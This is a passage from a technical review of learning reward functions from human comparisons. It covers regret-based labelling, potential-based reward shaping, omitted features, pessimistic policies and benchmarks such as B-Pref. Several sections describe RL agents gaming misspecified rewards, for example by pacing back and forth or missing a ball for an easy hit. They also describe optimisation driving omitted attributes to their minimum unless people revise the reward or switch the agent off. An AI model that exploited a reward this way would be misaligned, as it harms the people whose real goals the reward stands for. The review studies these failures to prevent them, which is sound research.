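Both results assume infinite data, in which labellers judge every pair so often that the exact proportion of choices is known, and both assume that labellers make errors exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. These errors reveal how much better one clip is than another. A clip that wins 88% of the time is better by 2, and one that wins 98% of the time is better by about 4. Labellers who never erred would reveal only the order. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the order isn't enough. One action is safe and earns 0,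 and the other wins a prize or loses 10, with equal chances. The gamble is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10, but error-free labellers who judge by partial return would rank the win first, the safe outcome second and the loss last whether the prize is 9 or 11.

Ordinary experiments also don't cover "all fragments", because they compare only clips of equal length. Skalse and colleagues leave the general effect of length limits to future work. Still, equal-length clips allow much less shaping than whole runs do, because a potential strong enough to help would usually change the order of many clips.

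Christiano and colleagues saw a slight gain with synthetic labels. Enough labels on short clips from anywhere in an episode would largely have reproduced the shape of the benchmark reward, so if shaping caused the gain, it probably came from how the reward network estimated rewards that the limited labels didn't determine.

### If people judge by regret

Now suppose that people take into account where a clip begins and ends. In a task without chance events, the regret of a clip is

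V*(first state) − [partial return + V*(last state)].

A clip's regret is the best return available at its start, minus the return the agent collected and the best return still available at its end. Two steps forward from the first square of the corridor have a regret of −3 − (−2 − 1) = 0. Two steps back from the third square have a regret of −1 − (−2 − 3) = 4. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so a labeller who judged by partial return would be indifferent. The regret model replaces partial return with negative regret in the Bradley-Terry formula, and predicts that people choose the forward clip 1 / (1 + exp(−4)) of the time, or about 98%.

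The 2022 paper by Knox and colleagues describes two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In one, the car is about to crash but has not yet touched the wall. In the other, it escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the partial return, so judging by partial return favours the car that is about to crash.

The usual fitting procedure assigns a score to each step so that the summed scores explain people's choices, even when those choices came from regret. Since regret is minus the sum of the optimal advantages, the scores that fit best are approximately the optimal advantages. In the corridor, these advantages are 0 for a step forward and −2 for a step back, which is exactly the reward shaped by V*.

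This is true in general. The optimal advantage of an action is its expected reward, plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, minus the value of the current state. The optimal advantage is therefore the benchmark reward shaped with its own optimal value function as the potential. Knox and colleagues pointed this out in 2023, and noted that Ng, Harada and Russell had singled out the same potential in 1999. With this potential, the best achievable return is 0 from every state, and the 1999 paper called this "a particularly easy value function to learn".

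One can also prove directly that using the optimal advantage as a reward preserves the best policies. In every state, the best action has an advantage of 0 and all other actions have negative advantages. No run can therefore total more than 0, and a run totals 0 only if every action in it is a best action. The argument works for any discount factor, including 0. An agent with the exact advantage function would not need reinforcement learning, since it could take the highest-scoring action in each state. Knox and colleagues recommend doing this with the fitted function too, and interpret language model training the same way.

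The shaping can be harmless even if the labellers' foresight is imperfect. Suppose a labeller has a mistaken estimate of each state's value, and judges a clip by its partial return plus the change in estimated value from beginning to end. In a task without chance events, the fitted score is then the benchmark reward shaped by the mistaken estimate. Because the intermediate estimates cancel in the sum, the best policies stay the same as long as the estimate is 0 in the end states. A bad estimate only slows the agent's learning, as the bad potential did in the corridor.

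The goal changes if labellers reward good positions without equally penalizing their loss. The 2018 Pong agent that missed the ball and then collected an easy hit may be an example. If the rewards had followed a true potential, the agent would have lost as much reward by missing as the better position gave it, so the trick would not have increased its total reward.

### Tests in small gridworlds

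Knox and colleagues generated 100 random gridworlds to test whether a fitted advantage speeds learning. The agent moved between squares that carried small rewards or penalties, and certain squares ended the episode in success or failure. A program labelled 100,000 pairs of clips by regret, without errors. They then ran Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated return for every action in every state, on the true reward and on the fitted function. Q-learning learned faster on the fitted function than on the true reward, and faster still on the exact optimal advantage.

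The result confirms the mathematics under very favourable conditions. The largest of these worlds had 150 squares and four actions, so the fitted function had 600 entries, and the program supplied over 160 labels for each entry, whereas Christiano and colleagues had 700 human labels for a whole robot task. The program's labels were also error-free and followed the regret model by construction, so the experiment couldn't show whether people's labels have the same effect.

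Two details of the set-up favoured the fitted function. The researchers tuned Q-learning's settings on ten fitted functions and reused them for the true reward. They also started every entry in the table at 0, which is the correct value of the best action in each state under the optimal advantage but usually not under the true reward. Wiewiora showed that shaping is equivalent to better initial estimates, so the experiment in effect compared a learner that started with nearly correct estimates with one that didn't, and the first would be expected to do better. Each world also had only one run per condition, although using 100 worlds makes up for much of that.

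A second set of experiments found that the agent can learn the wrong behavior because comparisons don't fix the zero point, so the fitted scores may be too high or too low overall. Adding 1.5 to every score in the corridor makes a forward step worth 1.5 and a step back worth −0.5. Each step forward and back then earns 1 in total, so the agent does better by pacing forever than by reaching the goal. If the scores are too low, the agent may instead hurry to end the episode, even by failing.

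A world's best loop is the most rewarding path that returns to its starting point. Knox and colleagues predicted that an agent trained on the fitted function would avoid ending the episode if this loop earned more than 0, and would seek to end it if the loop earned less than 0. They compared this agent with one that took the highest-scoring action, in 1,080 runs across 90 worlds. The two agents performed differently in 75 runs, and the researchers had correctly predicted the better agent in 73 of those. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

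This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the worlds had only three to ten squares. The study also doesn't explain what makes the best loop positive or negative in a given fit, so a designer can't tell in advance which way the agent will err.

One remedy is to include clips that continue after the episode ends, with a true reward of 0 for each extra step. This gives the scores a fixed zero point. In 30 of the larger worlds, it moved the highest score in each state closer to 0, but the researchers warn that a bias for or against ending the episode often remains.

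### Do people judge by regret?

The best evidence comes from the 2022 study by Knox and colleagues, who recruited people online to judge clips of a delivery van on a grid of 100 squares. The van earned 50 for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Each step cost 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Squares could also contain coins or roadblocks. Participants learned the rewards as sums of money and practised driving the van themselves. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 judgements from 50 people.

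The regret model predicted the judgements with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving the recorded answer a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%. The regret model is modestly better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because the data include answers of "same", for which no model can have a loss below 0.69.

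Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more, with correlations of about 0.3, which partial return alone can't explain.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change how people judge. In one experiment, they trained people to calculate regret or partial return in the van game, then showed them a different game with a spaceship. People without this training followed regret more closely than the group trained on partial return followed partial return. People seem to judge by regret without being trained to, at least in simple games whose rewards they have just learned.

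But the way people judge can change. After training on one of the two measures, people followed it significantly more closely when they judged further clips of the van. Changing only the question had smaller effects. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers significantly towards partial return, while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them only slightly towards regret. Each of these groups had nine or ten people, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

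The results were also mixed when the researchers added tunnels that sent the van to a random place. A bad decision can then turn out well by chance, and people could reasonably reward either the decision or the outcome. Only judgements of the decision correspond to the optimal advantage.

If regret fully described human labels, agents should regularly learn faster from them than from labels computed by adding up the benchmark reward, because only the human labels contain foresight. In the 2017 and 2018 experiments, agents seldom learned faster from human labels, and Enduro was the clearest exception.

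There are several possible reasons. Christiano and colleagues told labellers to judge only what happened in the clip, which probably led them to judge by partial return. Most of the robot tasks already had dense rewards, so foresight probably mattered less. And a person watching two seconds of Qbert may have little idea what the best next move is, whereas the van's drivers could see the whole map. The evidence therefore supports the regret model better as a description of how people judge simple, fully visible tasks than as an explanation of gains on benchmarks.

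### Why a good shape speeds learning

A learner without hints must, in the worst case, visit every state to be sure it has not missed a better reward. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) proved that a rough estimate of the state values can let the learner skip much of this exploration.

UCBVI-Shaped modifies UCBVI, an algorithm that explores by optimistically assuming that little-known actions may lead to high returns. UCBVI becomes less optimistic about an action each time it tries it. UCBVI-Shaped also receives an estimate Ṽ of the value of each state and a factor β of at least 1. It caps its optimistic value estimate for each state at β times Ṽ, and uses Ṽ to scale the bonus for little-known actions.

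Suppose the agent stands at a fork. The true values of the left and right paths are 0.8 and 0.3, the estimates are 0.6 and 0.2, and β is 1.5, so the ceilings are 0.9 and 0.3. The agent's optimistic value for the left path stays at or above 0.8, while its value for the right path can't exceed 0.3, so it soon stops going right. It also stops exploring the states it can reach only that way. The states that remain make up what Gupta and colleagues call the effective state space.

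The proof requires every state's true value to be at most β times its estimate. If the estimate for the left path were 0.1, its ceiling would be 0.15, and the agent would wrongly rule out the better path. A larger β guards against such errors but weakens the guidance. With the original estimates and a β of 4, the ceiling for the right path would be 0.8, so the agent could no longer rule it out.

The main theorem limits the agent's total shortfall, meaning the return it loses over the whole of training compared with the best policy. Apart from logarithmic factors, the main part of the limit is proportional to

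H β Ṽ_max √(N A T),

where H is the number of steps in an episode, Ṽ_max is the highest estimated value, N is the number of states in the effective state space, A is the number of actions and T is the number of episodes. The other part depends on how clearly the estimate separates bad actions from good ones, and grows only with the logarithm of T. As the main part grows with the square root of N times T, halving the effective state space halves the number of episodes needed to bring the average shortfall down to a given level. The comparable limit for the unmodified algorithm contains H² in place of H β Ṽ_max and counts all the states.

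Gupta and colleagues tested the mechanism in simulated mazes, using estimates made by randomly scaling the true values. Shaping helped most in a double corridor, where the agent started in the middle and the whole right side was useless. It helped much less in a single corridor with the goal at the far end, since even uninformed exploration had only one way to go. Setting β to 1.2 or 1.5 gave similar results, but very large values slowed learning, especially in the corridors.

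The size of the gain therefore depends on the task and on how well the learner explores without help. This fits the Enduro result, where human feedback made up for A3C's poor exploration. It also suggests that a learned reward should speed learning most in tasks with many dead ends that a person can recognise at a glance.

### Where the guarantees stop

UCBVI-Shaped, the algorithm from Gupta and colleagues, knows the task reward from the start, stores a separate entry for each state, and uses the value estimate to cap optimism rather than adding it to the reward. An agent trained on a learned reward does not run this algorithm. Their theorem explains how knowing which states are promising can reduce exploration, but it does not quantify the reduction for a neural network trained on human comparisons.

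According to Bahrpeyma's 2026 review, theorists understand well when shaping preserves the best policies, but they have only limited results on when it makes a task easier, and each result applies to a particular construction. Even Wiewiora's equivalence between shaping and better initial estimates is conditional. A learner with shaping and a learner with better initial estimates behave identically only if adding the same amount to the estimates for all actions in a state does not affect which action they choose. The equivalence may also fail for neural networks, because changing the estimate for one state changes the estimates for others.

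Another difficulty is that the learned reward usually changes during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that a changing potential can still preserve the best policies. Each step must subtract the old state's potential as it stands when the agent leaves, and add the new state's potential as it stands when the agent arrives. The potential added on arrival then cancels the potential subtracted in the following step, just as it does when the potential is fixed.

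Many systems break this pattern because they store old steps and learn from them again later. If a system updates the arrival term of a stored step but not the departure term, the terms no longer cancel when summed. If it recalculates both with the newest potential, each version of the reward is safe by itself, but the learner is trained on a series of different problems. The theorems don't cover how this affects a neural network's learning.

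Finally, the guarantees cover additions to a known reward. Extending them to a learned reward requires a proof that it equals the known reward plus a potential term. Knox and colleagues proved this for the case where labellers judge by regret and the learned reward fits their preferences perfectly. In practice, labellers follow regret only roughly and the fit has errors. A reward close to the optimal advantage should also be very easy to learn from, but the frozen reward models of 2018 were not.

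### Three ways a learned reward can acquire its shape

In theory, a learned reward can guide an agent better than the benchmark reward in three ways. One is through the labellers' foresight. When people prefer a clip because it leads somewhere good, they pass on part of their knowledge of V*. Only this way adds information from a person.

Comparisons also leave part of the reward undetermined. For example, when labellers compare only whole runs, their choices don't determine the potential, and more labels of the same kind don't change this. Whether the resulting reward shape helps depends on the network and the fitting procedure.

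The remaining way shaping can arise is through the network's generalisation from limited data. In a corridor where entering the goal earns a reward of 1 and nothing else earns any, the labels might show only that the clip from the second square to the goal is preferred to a clip spent near the start. A model that gives 0.5 to each of the last two steps fits this as well as one that gives 1 to the final step. The agent then gets a useful signal one step early. But unless the model also penalises the step back, the agent can move back and forth between the second and third squares and collect 0.5 repeatedly. Enough clips that stop on the third square would correct the error, but they would remove the early signal too.

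Experimenters can partly separate these routes. A program that labels clips by partial return uses no foresight, so any shaping it produces must come from the freedom in the comparisons or from the network's generalisation. If the gain shrinks as the program labels more clips, generalisation from limited data is the likelier source. To isolate foresight, an experimenter could split one pool of people into two groups, show both the same clips, and ask one group about immediate outcomes and the other about the quality of the decisions. Both groups would see the same features, so if agents learned faster from the answers about decisions, foresight would be the most likely reason.

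## Theory of features: what an omitted or unvaried feature costs

The theory of shaping assumes that the reward describes the right goal, but it may not. The reward may omit a feature people care about, or it may include the feature when how much they care about it can't be inferred from the comparisons. A reward with two features is enough to show both errors.

### A reward as a weighted sum

The simplest model gives each step the reward w·φ, where φ is a list of feature values and w is a list of weights. The dot means that each feature is multiplied by its weight and the results are added up. If φ(A) stands for the feature totals over clip A, the partial return of the clip is w·φ(A). The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two partial returns, which is

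w·φ(A) − w·φ(B) = w·[φ(A) − φ(B)].

A comparison therefore gives information about the weights only through the difference in features between the two clips.

Suppose people judge a walking robot by its speed and smoothness, with true weights (1, 2). In every pair of clips the labellers see, the clip that is faster by d is also smoother by d, so its true score is higher by d + 2d = 3d. Any two weights that add up to 3 predict the same choices, including (3, 0), (0, 3) and even (5, −2). More labels of this kind would make the estimate of the sum more precise, but wouldn't show how to divide it between the two features. Penalising the sum of the squared weights, a common guard against overfitting, would give (1.5, 1.5).

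Now take a new pair in which clip A is faster than clip B by 3 but less smooth by 2.

| Reward | Weights | Score of A minus score of B | Predicted chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | (1, 2) | −1 | 27% |
| Learned from the comparisons | (1.5, 1.5) | +1.5 | 82% |
| Hand-designed, speed only | (1, 0) | +3 | 95% |
| Speed only, fitted to the comparisons | (3, 0) | +9 | over 99% |

The learned reward and the hand-designed reward both favour the wrong clip. The learned reward does so because its training data lacks variation, and comparisons between equally fast clips that differ in smoothness would correct it. No comparisons could correct the hand-designed reward's lack of coverage, because it has no smoothness weight to adjust.

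The last row shows that a reward that depends only on speed, with a fitted weight of 3, predicts the original comparisons exactly as well as the true reward does. Researchers who test a reward model only on more comparisons of the same kind would therefore see high accuracy and miss both faults.

An added feature may improve predictions for reasons other than coverage. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, asked 15 drivers to compare simulated manoeuvres. They first fitted weights to four hand-coded features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. They then added a fifth feature, computed by a small neural network trained on each driver's answers. It improved predictions on new pairs for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. But the network's inputs were the car's position across the road, its heading, its speed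 and its distance from the other car, all of which the hand-coded features already used in some form. For one driver, the network learned a sharp preference for driving exactly straight, whereas the hand-coded term was a gentle curve. Much of the gain therefore probably came from better weighting.

### How optimisation drives down an omitted attribute

Choosing the wrong clip once does little harm, but an agent in training searches a huge range of behaviour for whatever earns the most reward. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when this search must eventually leave people worse off.

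In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, and more of each is better. Limited resources force trade-offs between them, and each attribute has a minimum. The agent's reward rises with some of the attributes but leaves out at least one. The agent eventually maximizes this reward.

If the agent settles on a state, every attribute omitted from the reward must be at its minimum there. Otherwise, the agent could lower an omitted attribute slightly without reducing its reward, then use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the reward includes. That would raise its reward, so it would not have settled.

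Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommendation system. True utility is the sum of four attributes that people value: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose that each attribute has a minimum of 0, that the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), and that its reward covers only revenue and engagement.

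| Stage | Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1, 7.1, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The incomplete reward helps at first but does harm later, so the harm would not show up in an experiment that stopped midway. This pattern supports the prediction that an advantage from feature coverage should last, and may grow, as training continues.

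An omitted attribute at its minimum may not be a disaster, since people may care little about it. A second theorem gives the exact condition under which the loss can become arbitrarily large. Roughly, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, and the minimum of an omitted attribute must be low enough. Diminishing returns usually satisfy the first requirement, because each further gain in revenue is worth less while each further drop in well-being hurts more.

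For robots, the most important assumption is that improving one attribute means giving up some of another. If the smoothest gait were also the fastest, a robot trained only for speed would walk smoothly anyway. The theorem therefore applies to features that trade off against each other, and a designer who leaves out a feature may not know whether it is one of them.

Including every attribute isn't enough either. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report a criticism by Neth that the model considers only rewards with missing attributes, when a reward may respond to all of them and still combine them too simply. They prove that such rewards can also be catastrophic, meaning that enough optimisation drives true value to its lowest level. In a simpler example, an agent sets two railway switches. People value the four settings at 0.9, 0.7,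 0.4 and 0, and the last one causes a crash. An agent that agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1 will choose the crash. The paper proves that such rewards exist but doesn't show that fitting would produce one. Still, if no labeller ever compared a crash with anything else, the value the agent learned for it would be largely a matter of chance.

### Limiting the damage

One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to make the agent leave the omitted attributes unchanged. If it does, and the reward is correct for the included attributes, every gain in reward is a gain in true utility. But this is hard in practice because the designer would have to protect attributes that nobody has listed.

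Another approach is to have a person regularly inspect the state and either revise the reward or switch the agent off. Without further assumptions, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately, because the agent might destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain elsewhere. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent wastes nothing and doesn't change the world too quickly. The person should then reward the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resources. In the recommendation example, the person should reward revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, then stop the agent. Combining regular revision with the restriction on omitted attributes leads to the best possible state, at least when returns diminish smoothly.

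*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the same work among proposals to limit how strongly an agent optimises. Stopping the recommendation system midway would have worked very well, but its reward was still rising then, so the reward did not indicate that it was time to stop.

Collecting comparisons throughout training resembles regular revision, because labellers keep judging new behaviour and the reward changes in response. A hand-designed reward changes only when its designer edits it. But the theorem assumes a person who sees the whole state and knows what matters most in it, and a labeller watching a two-second clip knows much less.

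### How the compared pairs limit the error

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, turned the point about feature differences into a bound on the error of a learned reward. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that people choose as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the feature differences in n comparisons, and let e be the error in the fitted weights. With probability at least 1 − δ,

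√(average of (e·xᵢ)²) ≤ C √((d + log(1/δ)) / n),

where C depends on the possible sizes of the features and weights. The left side is the typical error in the predicted score difference, averaged over the pairs in the data. More comparisons therefore make the reward accurate on pairs like those already labelled, but not necessarily on others. In the robot example, e is (0.5, −0.5) and every xᵢ has two equal entries, so the left side is 0. By this measure, the learned reward that chose the wrong clip is perfect.

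Varying a feature in only a few pairs helps only a little. If 99 of every 100 pairs differ by 1 in both features and the other differs by 1 in smoothness alone, the labels now determine both weights, but the score difference is 50 times as uncertain for the new pair, which differs by (3, −2), as for a common pair. Because errors shrink with the square root of the number of comparisons, predicting the new pair as accurately as a common pair takes about 2,500 times as many comparisons. If half of the pairs varied smoothness alone, the number needed for the new pair would fall by a factor of about 37. Zhu and colleagues therefore suggest asking about the pairs whose feature differences are covered worst by past comparisons.

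### Why a pessimistic policy helps

When an experimenter can't collect better comparisons, the agent can at least avoid relying on poorly known weights. Zhu and colleagues show why this matters with a choice among four actions, where the two relevant features have true weights (−1, 0.1).

| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 |
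| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

Labellers compare action 1 with action 2 many times, and action 2 with action 3 only once. Only the comparison between actions 2 and 3 gives information about the first weight. The labeller prefers action 2 in that comparison about 27% of the time, and the fitted first weight is then positive. The agent then usually chooses action 1 or 2, which is worse than action 4 by at least 1. More comparisons of actions 1 and 2 can't correct the mistake, so the average shortfall stays above 0.1 no matter how many are made.

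A pessimistic policy scores each action using the weights that are worst for it among those the data leave plausible, then takes the action with the highest score. Actions 1 and 2 score badly because they depend on the first weight, which the data barely constrain. Action 4 depends only on the second weight, which many comparisons determine well. Under this policy, the shortfall shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons. Simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons confirmed the difference between the two policies.

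The guarantee requires the comparisons to cover the features of the best policy, or of whatever policy the agent is meant to match. Pessimism also favours behaviour similar to the labelled clips. If those clips looked like clip B in the robot example, a pessimistic agent would probably reject the faster, jerkier clip A. Rejecting A is correct for the true weights (1, 2) but would be wrong for (2, 1), which fit the same labels.

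Pessimism does not help with an omitted feature, because the plausible weights cover only the features in the model, and the proof assumes that these are sufficient. If a model included only speed, more of the original comparisons would narrow the range of plausible weights for speed around 3.

Developers of language models commonly penalise the agent for departing from its original policy, which can serve a similar purpose. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, proved that such an agent can learn efficiently from the plain estimates, without explicit pessimism. The penalty keeps the probability of each response within a fixed factor of its original probability, so the agent can't rely entirely on one poorly understood response. Wu and colleagues count the penalty as part of the goal, and their guarantee weakens exponentially as the penalty is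 relaxed, so their result doesn't contradict that of Zhu and colleagues. In the experiments of *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), an ordinary reward model worked much better with the penalty, while a pessimistic one worked better without it. Some protection seems necessary, but using both kinds at once can make the agent too cautious.

### Why shaping cannot repair an omission

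Suppose a robot trained only for speed walks jerkily, and its designer adds potential-based shaping to fix this. The shaping terms cancel along a run, so they change every policy's return from a given start by the same amount. If clips A and B were whole runs from the same start, A's return under the speed-only reward would be 3 higher than B's with or without the shaping, whatever the potential.

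This is true even if the potential measures smoothness. The robot gets a bonus when its movement becomes smoother and loses it when the movement becomes jerky or the run ends. The shaping might help the robot learn to walk sooner, perhaps because smooth robots fall less often, but the best policy is as jerky as before. A half-trained robot could still look smoother, because the head start that Wiewiora described can take a while to wear off.

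To repair the omission, the designer has to give the robot a bonus for smoothness itself and let it keep that bonus. With a bonus of k per unit of smoothness, the score difference between A and B becomes 3 − 2k, so B, the right clip, scores higher only if k is above 1.5. But a large k causes the opposite error. With k = 10, a clip that is faster by 3 and less smooth by 1 would get the lower score, although people with the true weights would prefer it.

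A bonus that the designer intends only as guidance can change the goal too, as it did for the bicycle that rode in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to bonuses that were not potential-based. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on their paper with the same title, gives a numerical version of the bicycle example. Each move has a penalty of 1, and reaching the goal earns 100. With a bonus of 3 for each forward move, moving forward and then back earns 2 − 1 = 1, so riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. A bonus below 2 would have been harmless here, but the designer needs to know the penalty for moving to see this.

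A reward term can also both speed up learning and change the goal, which makes experiments with learned rewards harder to interpret. If smoothness can be computed from the robot's state, an experimenter could use it as a potential for one agent and give another agent a smoothness bonus that it keeps. Only the second agent has a new goal, so any gain in learning speed that both agents share can be attributed to shaping.

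### Networks that read raw observations

One objection is that modern reward models are networks that take camera images or a simulator's full state as input, rather than a short list of features, so the designer can't forget to include a visible feature.

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, agree that such networks spare the designer from choosing features. But they argue that so many reward functions then fit the same human input that the robot needs a large, varied dataset to find the right one. For example, if a person shows a robot arm just once how to carry a cup around a laptop to avoid spilling on it, the robot could equally infer that the person wants the cup upright or likes curved paths. Bobu and colleagues worked with demonstrations, but comparisons leave the same ambiguity.

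In the walking example, a network could fit every comparison by measuring speed and ignoring smoothness. It would then behave like the (3, 0) reward in the first table, even though the images show both features. What it learns depends partly on which feature is easier to extract from the images, and experimenters can test this by adding irrelevant features.

The theory is also weaker for networks. When Zhu and colleagues extended their bound to rewards that are not weighted sums, it gained a term that depends on the curvature of the reward function and does not shrink with more comparisons. They leave open whether a better proof could remove this term. The weaker guarantee is not evidence that networks fail.

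Bobu and colleagues suggest teaching a robot its features first. To teach distance from a laptop, a person moves the robot's arm from directly above the laptop to a comfortable distance, giving the robot a series of positions ordered by that feature. The robot then learns how to combine its features into a reward. This usually worked better than training a network to learn the features and the reward together, though the results were less clear when novices taught the features in a simulator.

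The objection is strongest when people keep labelling during training. If the learned reward undervalues smoothness, the robot will start to walk fast and jerkily. Labellers can then compare the new clips with slower, smoother ones, which supplies the missing variation. The same answers could never add smoothness to a reward whose only feature is speed. But further labelling corrects the undervalued feature only while the robot still sometimes walks smoothly. If all its clips are equally jerky, the difference in smoothness is again zero in every pair.

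## Experiments with computer-generated preferences

When a program labels clips by their benchmark reward, as in the 2017 experiments, feature coverage can't explain a gain. If an agent trained on the learned reward outscores one trained on the benchmark reward, the learned reward is better shaped, the researchers trained the two agents differently, or the difference is due to chance. If it scores lower, the shortfall measures how much performance is lost by learning the reward from comparisons.

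The program that generates the preferences normally compares the partial returns of clips, as it does for drone manoeuvres in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025), so its labels also ignore what could happen after a clip ends. The exception is the gridworld tests of Knox and colleagues, whose program labelled clips by regret.

A learned reward can still depend on a new feature by accident. Upright robots usually run further than fallen ones, so a network trained on labels about speed may also reward uprightness. That might help the robot learn or mislead it. This isn't feature coverage, because the labels weren't based on anyone's preference for an upright robot.

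### PEBBLE and B-Pref

The 2017 system used algorithms that learn from the agent's newest behaviour and then discard it, because they work better when the reward keeps changing. However, they need a great deal of experience to learn from. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead used an algorithm that stores and reuses old experience. Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE recalculates the reward of every stored step so that the agent doesn't learn from outdated rewards.

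PEBBLE also lets the agent explore before anyone labels anything. An untrained agent moves more or less at random, and clips of random movement are hard to judge and provide little information. Exploring first makes the clips in the early comparisons more varied. The agent is rewarded during exploration according to how far its current state is from similar states it has already visited, which drives it towards unfamiliar ones. Lee and colleagues found that PEBBLE outperformed earlier preference-based methods on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks.

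The exploration phase may speed up learning whatever the reward, which complicates any comparison with agents trained on the benchmark reward. In *B-Pref*, a set of standard tests for preference-based methods, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) therefore gave those agents the same exploration phase.

B-Pref has two walking tasks, one for a two-legged robot and one for a four-legged robot, and two robot-arm tasks, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole. The walking tasks used between 500 and 2,000 labels, and the arm tasks used 10,000 or 20,000. Contractors in 2017 took three to five seconds per pair, and at that rate a person would need 17 to 28 hours to supply 20,000 labels.

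For walking, the score is the agent's return divided by the return of an agent trained on the benchmark reward, so a score of 1 means the learned reward did as well. For the arm, it is the success rate. Each result combines ten runs, which is better than the three or five used in 2017. Lee and colleagues describe the performance of both PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method as "fairly efficient" when the labels are correct, with PEBBLE ahead on most tasks. They treat the agent trained on the benchmark reward as the standard to reach, and do not claim that a learned reward beat it.

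The learned reward also followed the benchmark reward reasonably well over time when the two were compared step by step along runs of fully trained PEBBLE agents. Its scale was different because the network's output is limited to a fixed range. A learned reward that came much earlier than the benchmark reward would not have followed it this closely. However, the comparison covers only trained agents, and shaping matters most when an agent has just started learning.

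Shaping was unlikely to help on these tasks in any case. Lee and colleagues used only dense benchmark rewards to keep exploration problems, which a well-shaped reward should solve, out of the results.

### Ties and wrong labels

One program in B-Pref answered "equal" when the two clips' totals differed by less than a tenth of the agent's current average total per clip. Another discarded a pair if neither clip's total reached that threshold. On the four-legged robot, both worked better than a program that always picked the higher total, so part of the difficulty of learning a reward comes from requiring a choice for every pair. A likely reason, at least for the ties, is that a forced choice between two nearly equal clips pushes their predicted rewards apart, whereas a tie keeps them close.

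Wrong answers were more damaging. When the program gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, or chose at random with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula, both methods often performed poorly. Training the reward model to be only 95% sure of each label hardly helped. Ibarz and colleagues had found that similar error rates did little harm in most Atari games, perhaps because their reward models had several thousand labels, enough for errors to average out.

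More recent work is consistent with B-Pref's findings. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) cites evidence that standard reward models deteriorate once more than 10% of labels are wrong. The paper proposes rewarding steps for their similarity to the whole set of preferred clips, which reduces the effect of any single wrong label. Every method it tested got worse when 40% of labels were wrong. Experiments with error-free labels therefore probably understate how hard it is to learn a reward from people, unless human foresight offsets their labeling errors.

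### Tasks that hardly need a reward

Many recent studies use offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour without trying anything out itself. This suits preference learning well because the clips to compare already exist, so nobody has to run a half-trained robot to get new ones. But it creates an unexpected difficulty when comparing two rewards.

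In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) replaced every reward in the standard offline benchmarks with either zero or the average reward across the dataset. On many benchmarks, the agents did about as well as with the true reward, or better. Matching the true reward's performance on these benchmarks is therefore not evidence that a learned reward is good, since a reward of zero can match it too.

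The quality of the recordings explains much of this. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), an earlier version of the same work, reports tests of four common offline algorithms. When all the recordings came from experts, the agents could often reach expert performance without a meaningful reward. In mazes where the recorded agent had travelled to random goals, removing the reward made performance much worse.

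Li and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, went further and trained agents on the negative of the true reward. On many benchmarks, these agents still performed well and behaved safely. Offline algorithms are pessimistic about actions that the data don't cover, so the agent has a reason to stay in familiar situations for as long as possible. If the data show a hopping robot that is almost always on its feet, the agent must keep the robot upright to stay within the data, and it will probably hop much as the recorded robot did. Li and colleagues proved that, with suitably biased data, any reward from a given class leads to nearly the best policy, even if the class doesn't include the true reward.

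An offline comparison therefore needs a zero-reward baseline and is informative only where that baseline does badly. Shin and colleagues found that it does badly when the recordings vary widely in quality or come from several tasks. They also built new tasks. In one, the recordings showed a point moving between random places in a maze, and a person's preferences taught the agent to circle the maze anticlockwise without stopping. No recording contained a full circuit, so imitation alone could hardly have produced one.

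### Twelve offline tasks with sixty comparisons

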